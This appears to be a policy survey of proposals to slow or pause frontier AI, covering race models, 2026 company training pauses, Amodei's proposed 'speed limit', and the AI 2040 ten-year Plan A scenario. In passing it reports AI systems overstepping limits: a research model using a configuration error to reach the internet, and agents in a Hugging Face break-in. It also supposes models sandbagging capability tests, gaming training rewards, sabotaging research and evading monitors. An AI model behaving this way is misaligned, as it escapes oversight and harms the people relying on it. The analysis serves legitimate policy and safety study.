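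Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns that such behaviour doesn't prove racing is in each side's interest. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first. The cities are racing, but a city gains nothing by winning if the horses are full of soldiers.

Rivals also have a reason to agree early, even if the slowdown itself starts later. When Abraham and colleagues extend their model over many rounds, each country can threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. The threat is strong while AI able to replace human thinking on most tasks is unlikely to arrive in the next round. Once such AI might arrive at any moment, a cheater could win before the punishment began.

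### When one side is ahead

In the examples so far, neither side has a head start. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider a race in which one country is ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, and that pausing to maximise safety carries none. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with little doubt about what it takes to win. It gives the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

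| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Cost of catastrophe needed for a stable mutual pause | What happens just below that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | Both race |
| 73% | 2.8 | Both race |
| 88% | 3.6 | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

The laggard becomes harder to persuade as the gap grows. A leader with an 88 percent chance of winning gains only 9 percentage points by racing while its rival pauses, but the laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses. A leader that wants an agreement may therefore have to make it more attractive to the laggard.

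One way is to make losing less frightening. If the loser in the bottom row kept 30 percent of the value of winning, the harm from catastrophe needed for a mutual pause would fall from 3.6 to 2.2. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the US make a preventive attack against it less likely by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A convincing assurance would also weaken a rival's reasons to race.

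These models treat each country as a single decision-maker, but Roussel and colleagues note that a president facing an election may prefer a quick gain to a safer long-term result. The models can show that an agreement is compatible with self-interest, but not how likely governments are to reach one.

### The danger of slowing too soon

The leader also has a reason not to slow down before an agreement is firm. If it slows and its rival does not, its lead shrinks, leaving it less time to spend on safety when the most dangerous systems come within reach. A closer race also puts both sides under more pressure to take risks. A national law that binds only the leading country's companies has the same drawback, as does a treaty that makes the leader share its methods and then collapses.

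If a leader that is 12 months ahead stops for six months while AI is still fairly safe, and its rival continues at full speed, the leader has six months left to use near the danger point. It has given up six months of research near that point for six months of research on weaker systems, which is a bad trade if researchers learn more from more advanced ones.

But if the rival depends on copying the leader's models, it may slow down during the pause because there is less to copy. If its pace halves, the leader keeps nine months of its lead and gives up only three late months for six early ones. That is a good trade unless a late month is worth more than twice as much as an early one. The rival might also stop because it feels less need to hurry, in which case the leader loses nothing. But a government cannot count on either response, and the leader would probably lose some of its lead.

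The leader can avoid much of this downside by making a conditional offer. It can promise to slow once its rival verifiably does, and keep its lead until then. Meanwhile, governments can set up the inspections and legal powers they would need to slow AI later, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes".

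## Waits of weeks and months between AI models

In 2026 the two leading American AI companies began to slow parts of their work for safety reasons. Each company acted alone, and the pauses lasted from eleven days to at least six weeks. They were much shorter than the ten-year plan in section 6, but they are the only real slowdowns so far. They came with a proposal for a law that would make every leading company wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

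### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The number of signatories later rose to 1,171. They wrote that leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve too fast for people to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

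The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not specify how long a slowdown should last or what level of capability should trigger one. Their position was more cautious than that of the 2023 letter, which demanded a six-month pause. But they included people who run the research, such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

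One signatory, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Suppose automation would make AI progress ten times as fast as it is now. Holding it to three times today's rate would spread one year of that progress over more than three years, although the public would still see AI improve faster than ever before.

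### How Dario Amodei changed his mind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that it would emerge wherever there was enough data and computation. He also thought authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democratic countries slowed down, and he could not see how anyone would convince them to stop.

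By June, Amodei wanted binding rules but did not yet want to slow AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating leading models like aircraft, with compulsory testing by outside experts and a government power to block dangerous releases. He wrote that stronger measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but he did not want to act before the evidence justified it.

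In September Amodei decided that the time had come, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with this help. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was equally misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

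Amodei also said he had seen little point in the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models. He now believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to advance alignment. This is close to the view that alignment is moderately hard and that the first years of added research would help a lot.

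His plan has three steps, though not necessarily in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They need government support, because some kinds of agreement between competitors are legally difficult.
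3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei therefore went from seeing China as the reason a slowdown could not work to seeing it as a possible partner in one. His two reasons, faster progress and a frightening accident, make slowing more desirable but do not by themselves make China more likely to agree, so they do not answer his January objection. In his follow-up essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted the US to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. He welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help build trust, but it does not commit either country to slow down.

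Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes a law with five elements instead:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies must assess the risks whenever they start to train a leading model or use one internally.
- **Outside testing.** The government can block a dangerous model's release, training or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The evaluators in his first step become compulsory.
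- **A speed limit.** Companies must wait before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- **Capability thresholds.** A company cannot train or deploy a model beyond a set level until its safety and security have improved to match.

The speed limit is the most specific of these. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. The company could still use the new model for safety research during the wait. He wants to prevent successive generations of AI systems from each building the next without any human involvement or understanding. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2040, gives another reason to limit the models that do AI research. Limiting them would delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage that research or align the next model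 to themselves instead of to people.

A fixed wait is also easier to enforce than a safety threshold, since an inspector can check a date without judging whether a model is aligned. But someone still has to decide which models are significantly more capable and which research counts as safety work. A company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, or use a new model to make training more reliable and call this safety work.

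### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI slowed first. In early August it told Axios that it was pausing some work on Astra, an unreleased model with dangerous hacking skills. It also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

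OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. Those rules committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had never before paused any AI development over safety.

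Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the two weeks to secure its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses, and expand its monitoring. The new monitoring system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. According to Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it monitors. This is a safety tax, the extra resources a developer uses to build AI more safely, and it continues after the pause ends.

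The effect on OpenAI's pace was harder to see. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause, but it had resumed some smaller ones. Chief executive Sam Altman still expected to release new models soon, and said the delay would affect later releases. Some commentators complained that nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had finished the security work. They also pointed out that a company could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and that outsiders would find it hard to tell.

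In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It now trains them without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds that the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around its training systems, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The error had come to light only a month after OpenAI announced its first round of security work, so two weeks had not been enough to make its research systems secure.

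Anthropic was slower to act. In February it had withdrawn a promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. In August, days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if its safety work was not good enough by January.

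Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, using its models for much of the searching. It also stopped releasing new leading models to the public until it had better defences against misuse.

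Most of the results the two companies reported were in security and monitoring. This work can stop a misaligned model from causing harm and make a model harder for a rival to steal, but it does not make the model better aligned. The pauses therefore show that companies can find urgent work to do in a few weeks, but they give much less evidence about how far a few weeks would advance alignment.

Anthropic also adopted a short version of the wait that Amodei wants in law. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

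### How much a fixed wait slows progress

Suppose that a company needs 90 days to develop each generation of its models and must wait 90 days before starting the next. Each generation then takes 180 days, so the wait halves the pace. Now suppose that automated research cuts the development time to 30 days. With the same wait, each generation takes 120 days instead of 30, so the pace is a quarter of what it would be without the wait. Four such waits add 360 days.

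In general, if a generation takes *g* days and the wait is *w* days, the pace falls to *g*/(*g* + *w*) of what it would have been:

| Development time per generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |
| 10 days | 42% | 14% | 10% |

The same wait has a larger effect when research is faster, which is why Amodei calls it a speed limit. Cutting the development time from 90 days to 10 would raise the number of generations from about 4 a year to more than 36 without a wait, but only from 2 to fewer than 4 with a 90-day wait. A regulator would not have to predict how fast automated research will be, because the 90-day wait alone would keep generations below about four a year.

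But this illustration assumes that work on the next generation stops during the wait, which Amodei's proposal does not require. The company's staff could carry on with the help of its previous model. Suppose that research goes half as fast with the previous model as with the new one. In a 90-day wait, the company would do half the work on a 90-day generation, and it would finish the rest in 45 days once it could use the new model. The generation would take 135 days instead of 180, and four waits would add six months instead of a year. If the company could build the next model in 30 days with the new model, it could do so in 60 with the previous one, before the wait ended.

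A company that had to wait after every model might also train fewer models and make each one a larger improvement. Researchers would then lose some of the benefit of slowing down, because they would have fewer intermediate systems in which to catch new problems.

A more detailed forecast also suggests that the delay would be fairly short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled the proposals the day after Amodei published them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small. These are his median estimates:

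| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These estimates are very uncertain, but they are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, companies would have to wait about seven months after each model to put off the second milestone by a year. Amodei's proposal would let an agency lengthen the wait that much, but a seven-month wait would be far more drastic than the rule he suggests starting with.

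Lifland expects even less from Anthropic's six-week training delay. His model predicts that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The company's other research continues during the delay, so it can start the training run in January with better methods than it had in November. Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a company that releases a model late can lose customers and fall behind its competitors even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

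The size of the American lead also limits how long American companies could wait if China did not do the same. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A law that delayed them by five months would use up about two-fifths to five-sixths of that lead, and a year's delay would use up all of it.

### What supporters and critics made of the plan

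Within hours of Amodei's September essay, his competitors Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed its call, as did Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips these companies train on, disagreed. We would expect this support if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it could count on the others to do the same. But a company that expects no agreement can also endorse one without giving anything up, so the endorsements are weak evidence of what these leaders would sign.

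David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape rules to serve themselves, for instance by keeping out competitors. Anthropic had faced the same suspicion in June, when it said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A sceptical blogger wrote in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) that a pause would be convenient for Anthropic, which would keep its billions of dollars in revenue while its competitors stood still. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also described the June proposal as part of a safety story that strengthens Anthropic's market position.

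Anthropic would gain from a rule that kept its competitors behind it, but the charge of self-interest is weaker against a wait than against a complete freeze, which would preserve every company's current position. The company with the best model for doing research would lose the most from a wait, and companies that were behind could use the time to catch up. The proposed law would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small newcomers.

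Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little, and object that it warns of the dangers of self-improving AI while racing to build it. The training delay and the 14-day wait slow Anthropic somewhat, but it is still competing to build more capable AI.

Amodei says Anthropic takes part in a "race to the top", in which its good safety practices attract staff and customers and so push other companies to copy them. This works best when Anthropic is in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages others to race too. He thinks the safety practices at the "top" are still woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can have some of the same influence from second place, which weakens the case for trying to stay ahead.

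Mowshowitz's deeper objection is to Amodei's claim that "with the right choices" people can make the risks of AI very small. He says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks careful engineering solves most of the problems with today's systems, but that this does not show it will be enough for superintelligence. If alignment also needs scientific discoveries, a few extra months might not be long enough to solve it.

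He agrees with much of the proposed law, however. Like Amodei, he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules on frontier AI, and wants companies to stay liable for the harm they cause even if they obeyed the regulations. He also agrees that the US has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and supports Amodei's call for tighter controls on chips.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that a 14-day wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits would add 84 days. He considers this estimate generous because it assumes that six generations remain and that no progress happens during the waits. He wants Anthropic to stop whether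 or not its competitors do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

Lifland welcomes even the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise a method it may later need on a larger scale. His main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time alignment needs. He thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would have the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race no matter what the US offered, he would resume development as slowly as the US could manage without losing.

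## The case for pausing at roughly human level

Lifland wants the US to pause as soon as possible. Others would let AI advance, perhaps slowly, to roughly human level and pause there. They expect any pause to be short relative to the size of the alignment problem, so they want it to happen when AI systems can do most of the alignment research and already resemble the systems people fear.

### More research in each year

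Carlsmith calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow". One of AI 2040's authors thinks alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. If it takes 500 years, people working without AI help would complete 2 percent of the research in a ten-year pause. Finishing within the pause would require research to go 50 times as fast.

Expert-level AI systems might supply that speed, because developers can run many copies, each thinking faster than a person. Kokotajlo hopes for a billion AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed, who would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking in one calendar year. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander imagines spending tens of billions of researcher-years on alignment. Results would not grow in proportion, because experiments take time and people have to check the findings (section 7). By Amdahl's law, research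 can go 50 times as fast only if AI speeds up at least 98 percent of the work, however many copies there are.

More capable systems might work even faster, but people might be unable to control them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that roughly human-level AI is a "sweet spot", strong enough to transform the economy but weak enough for fairly ordinary methods to control, even if it is misaligned. A human expert can judge whether such a system did a task properly, and AI systems from other companies can monitor it for suspicious behaviour. Alexander would keep the systems in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Neither Kokotajlo nor Alexander expects these measures to contain a superintelligence.

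Carlsmith points out that an agreement has to allow AI systems of the right level, and enough compute to run them, so that they can work on alignment. A crude cap on compute may not allow this. If regulators cannot tell safety research from capabilities research, they have to restrict both, which leaves the AI systems that should be working on alignment unused.

### Research on the right systems

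An AI 2040 author imagines a long slowdown before 2017, when the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots, was introduced. Researchers would have spent the slowdown studying older designs, and most of their findings would have been little use for the systems that followed. The closer a pause comes to the dangerous systems, the less likely a new design is to make its findings obsolete.

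The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, calls the range of AI capability in which preparation helps most a "critical window". Suppose AI is two years away from this window and would normally pass through it in six months. A six-month pause today postpones the window, but researchers still get only six months inside it. They may get less, because chips and methods keep improving during the pause, and this stored-up progress, known as an overhang, lets developers catch up afterwards. If developers are still moving at double speed when they reach the window, they pass through it in three months. A slowdown therefore adds time inside the window only if it is still in effect when AI gets there.

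Some people compare trying to align human-level AI now to trying to make jet airliners safe while everyone still flies turboprops. One critic answers that engineers have not yet made the turboprops safe. Nobody can reliably align today's models, so researchers can still learn a lot from them. Another critic points out that few people have tried theoretical work, which might not need advanced models.

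The case for waiting also assumes that research on today's systems would be of limited use at human level, while research at human level would be very useful for superintelligence. Alexander himself thinks the methods that mostly work on current AI might mostly work on human-level AI too. If he is right, an early pause would waste less than the transformer example suggests. For the step up to superintelligence, he and Kokotajlo rely on the human-level systems, which might design new kinds of AI whose safety people can prove.

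### Paying the safety tax

A slowdown can also make safer but less efficient methods practical. Kokotajlo's main example is the way AI models reason. Today's models work through hard problems in written words, which their developers can read for signs of a hidden plan. Kokotajlo compares such a model to a person who forgets everything except their own notes, and who would struggle to keep up a complicated plot without writing it down. Future models might instead pass their internal numbers straight from one step to the next, in what researchers call "neuralese". People could not read it, but Kokotajlo supposes it might be five times as efficient as written reasoning. He imagines that other safety methods could need ten times as much compute.

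A company in a race could hardly accept a tenfold compute penalty. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 in AI 2040's scenario. At that rate, a tenfold penalty cancels 17 months of growth. Greenblatt puts the leading company's lead at only two to nine months, so if it alone accepted the penalty, it would fall behind. If an agreement imposed the penalty on every company, and inspectors could verify compliance, they would all reach the next level 17 months later and none would fall behind the others.

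Readable reasoning takes extra compute when running the models as well as when training them. If an AI researcher with readable reasoning needs ten times as much compute as one without it, the same chips can run only a tenth as many. A government that requires readable reasoning therefore gives up some research speed to get work it has more reason to trust.

Other safety taxes are mainly delays. Kokotajlo says companies probably train models on some programming exercises that nobody can solve as intended, so cheating is the only way to earn a reward. Developers look for these exercises and remove them, but a company racing its competitors has more urgent work. With more time, it could clean its training data properly.

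A crude cap on compute makes it harder to use safer but less efficient methods, because developers cannot make up for the inefficiency with more chips. It also gives them a stronger reason to adopt neuralese, which would get more out of the chips they have. This is one reason AI 2040 expects much less from a crude ten-year slowdown than from a well-run one.

But building more chips is dangerous if the agreement later collapses. Davidson compares the extra chips to dry tinder. In the AI 2040 scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so a hundredfold increase could shorten one from a year to about two weeks.

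Davidson leans towards freezing chip production first and letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could allow more chips, but it would be hard for them to destroy chips and factories that already existed. The drawback is that AI would have to improve through new methods, which leak to secret projects more easily than chips do and may include neuralese. Kokotajlo finds the idea reasonable but prefers to add chips, partly because he thinks a new design is much more likely than a larger version of a familiar one to break existing safety methods.

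### Five good years or ten poor ones

The AI 2040 author who thinks a five-year slowdown could beat a ten-year one is comparing two particular slowdowns. In the five-year one, developers move quickly but safely to more capable systems, use them for alignment research on the relevant designs, and incur a large safety tax. In the ten-year one, they stop at a low level of capability, incur no safety tax, and spend little time on the relevant designs.

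The five-year slowdown produces more relevant research than the ten-year pause if its average year is more than twice as productive. Suppose that in the ten-year pause, weak AI doubles the speed of research and a quarter of the findings still apply to later systems. That gives 10 × 2 × ¼, or five years' worth of relevant work at today's speed. Suppose the first two years of the five-year slowdown go the same way and produce one year's worth. Expert-level AI then makes research 20 times as fast for three years, and three-quarters of the findings apply, which adds 45 years' worth. Even if expert-level AI only tripled the speed of research, the five-year total would be nearly eight years' worth.

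The numbers are invented, but they show that late research does not need to be astonishingly fast to make up for five lost years. Ten good years would still be better than five if the agreement lasted. But an agreement with a 50 percent chance of collapsing within ten years has a 71 percent chance of lasting five, assuming the risk of collapse is the same every year.

The author also worries that governments may get only one chance to pause. A pause that achieves little could use up the leader's head start and the political will for another pause, and leave more chips in the world for the next race. If the public will accept only one pause, it should come when it would do the most good.

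Nobody knows whether that is true. OpenAI paused some of its work twice within a few months in 2026, although a company can pause far more easily than two rival governments can. An early pause might also develop the inspections and trust that a later one needs. The author thinks even a crude slowdown is probably better than none. A government that keeps waiting for the best moment may miss it (section 10).

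### Where human level begins and ends

A late pause needs a stopping point that governments can recognise. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines top-expert-dominating AI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence starts where AI's advantage over the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 on some test and the best humans scored 130, top-expert-dominating AI would start at 130 and superintelligence at 190. A government could pause anywhere between those two scores and still say it had stopped short of superintelligence.

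A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the first definition is unclear until someone puts a number on "virtually all". Other definitions use different thresholds. METR's *AGI* quotes a 1997 definition that requires AI people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The organisers of the February 2026 survey based their threshold on the share of jobs that AI could do.

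Another way to define human level is by how much output an AI company would lose without its human researchers. At first, its AI systems could only just continue the work alone. Later, the company would lose more output by switching off the AI systems than by removing the people. Later still, removing the people would reduce output by a quarter or less, which one forecaster counts as full automation of AI research. Any of these points could be called human level, and companies are unlikely to test which one they have reached by removing all their researchers.

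Three kinds of system are especially hard to place.

An AI system could be superhuman at mathematics and code but weak at judging research. The AI Futures Project separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A system could replace a company's whole coding staff while its taste was still worse than the best researchers'. A pause set to begin when AI matches top experts at virtually all tasks would not yet have started, but the system might already be a superb hacker, and it would speed up its developer's experiments. By the time its taste reached expert level, its coding could be far beyond any human's.

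The definition of human level depends on a system's weakest skills, even though the danger may come from its strongest ones. A safer rule would also cap particular skills, such as hacking and AI research. Carlsmith also warns against treating capability as a single quantity. Governments could permit narrow or less independent systems while holding back more dangerous kinds, but he doubts that the permitted systems would provide as many of the benefits of advanced AI as their advocates hope.

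An expert-level AI could run as millions of fast copies. A limit on capability alone would allow any number of them, because each copy is at human level. A copy that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person and never stops does 2,400 hours of thinking a day, more than a year of full-time human work. Nobody could read everything one copy writes, let alone a million copies.

Kokotajlo thinks that running more copies of a familiar design adds only a little risk. In his scenario, governments eventually ration compute and robots to keep economic growth to about one doubling a year, but they do so because faster growth would be destabilising. Over a thousand agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, which is a reason for more caution about the number of copies. A pause could limit both the capability of AI systems and the compute available to run them, but limiting compute would slow alignment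 research.

A model can do more without new training if its developer gives it better software to work with or more time to think, so a rule that limited only training would not cover these gains. The 2023 essay *We're not ready* listed such improvements, along with modest increases in scale, among the ways AI might soon become dangerous.

Davidson describes a related problem with AI 2040's plan, under which companies would publish their new methods and governments would forbid the most dangerous ones. Anyone who cheated could make their AI much more capable almost at once by using all the forbidden methods. Testers would therefore have to try each model with the best tools available and retest it as the tools improved. Governments would also have to pause AI development some way below the capability level they feared, to allow for tools not yet invented.

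### Who would call the stop

Alexander describes a ceiling on capability that the United States and China would raise at the same rate until they paused. Kokotajlo wants each country to regulate its own companies while the others check, rather than a single world regulator. Officials in rival countries would therefore have to agree from a set of test results that AI had reached the stopping point.

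Companies and governments would have many reasons to disagree about when to pause. Companies could earn a great deal by building slightly more capable models, and a government might suspect a rival of choosing a threshold that suited the rival's own models. A misaligned model might also deliberately do badly on the tests to make officials think it was still below the threshold.

In one of the AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises, AI systems at several companies warned that they did not think they could align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster because they feared someone else would win. This was only a game, but real executives would face the same pressure, and it would be strongest when a late pause was due to begin. Governments could leave less to argue about by agreeing on the tests, thresholds and safety margin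 years in advance.

### Slowing steadily from now

A rival proposal is to start slowing AI as soon as possible, so that the amount of progress made in 2025 would take 5 to 10 years, and to keep that pace until superintelligence arrives. There would be no human-level stopping point to define and no date when developers returned to full speed.

How well this would work depends on how far away human-level AI is:

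| Time to human level at 2025's pace | At a fifth of that pace | At a tenth of that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |

Suppose governments can keep an agreement going for only ten years and use it to slow AI progress five- to tenfold from the start. If human-level AI is six months away at 2025's pace, they would have 5 to 7.5 years left when it arrived, which they could use to move slowly through the most dangerous levels. If it is two years away, they would spend the whole decade on weaker systems. If they instead let AI advance at 2025's pace for those two years and then paused, they could have eight years for research at human level.

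Critics of the proposal reply that the right speed is as hard to choose as the right stopping point. Regulators would also still need to measure capability to tell whether it was rising at a fifth or half of its old pace. A complete stop is simpler to write into law and enforce. One critic would accept only a staircase like Carlsmith's, with each step lasting until there was broad agreement that scientists understood the most powerful systems. *We're not ready* proposed a similar series of small increases, with a pause after each, that might have to last for decades.

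felipecalerof treats slowing and pausing as different pressures on the same brake. Governments could slow AI as it approached the critical window, stop it there for a time, and let it rise slowly once researchers had learned most of what they could at that level. The slow rise would release some of the overhang, so a cheat would have less to gain by breaking the limit. To control the pace, felipecalerof would cap all the compute that companies use for research and development, because final training runs account for only about a tenth of it.

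AI 2040's scenario is a mixture of this kind. In it, developers approach human level over several years instead of one, then stop completely.

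## AI 2040: Plan A, a ten-year slowdown worked out in detail

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released on 9 July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for approaching human level slowly and then pausing there. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo wrote it as a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China adopt a policy called Plan A. They recommend Plan A but do not forecast that governments will adopt it. The later events in the scenario are their predictions of what would happen if governments did.

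"AI 2040: Plan A" presents its proposal as a story, on the grounds that most AI policies stop looking workable when someone tries to describe a plausible world in which they succeed. The story format also lets critics challenge the plan one step at a time.

### The timetable

In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did not act, according to the AI Futures Project's launch post. Plan A delays it by ten years.

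| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China make a deal, and large-scale AI research stops for about six months |
| 2030 | Inspections are ready, and research can resume under shared rules |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a common ceiling on AI capability, in step |
| About 2035 | AI reaches the level of top human experts, and the ceiling stops rising |
| About 2040 | Governments are confident enough in alignment to allow superintelligence |

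The deal begins with the chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that few companies can design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them, and that the US and China have influence over all of these companies and factories. The two governments tell them to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They then look for existing chips. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use whole power plants' worth of electricity, and sales records lead to many of the smaller ones. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips (section 9 covers the rest). The governments then move the chips they find to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's centres.

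Existing companies, such as OpenAI and Alibaba, keep training and selling models in these data centres, as long as the models stay below the ceiling. Other countries follow the same rules in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. AI still changes the economy very quickly. In the scenario, every American receives a yearly payment, which is $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

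About half of the ten-year delay comes from the slower climb to expert level, and the other half from the pause at that level. Going from expert level to superintelligence takes about five years under Plan A, compared with about two months in the group's scenario without a deal. At first, safety during the pause depends mainly on containing and monitoring the AI systems, because nobody yet knows whether they are aligned. Researchers use them cautiously to develop systems they have more reason to trust, which then do most of the alignment work (section 7).

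Around 2040, once people are very confident that these systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few especially dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Elected and party leaders still run ordinary policy. Building superintelligence requires even stronger evidence of alignment. In the story, superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says the timing is "just for narrative flow". He would wait until 2100 if the aligned systems reported that they needed that long to be sure.

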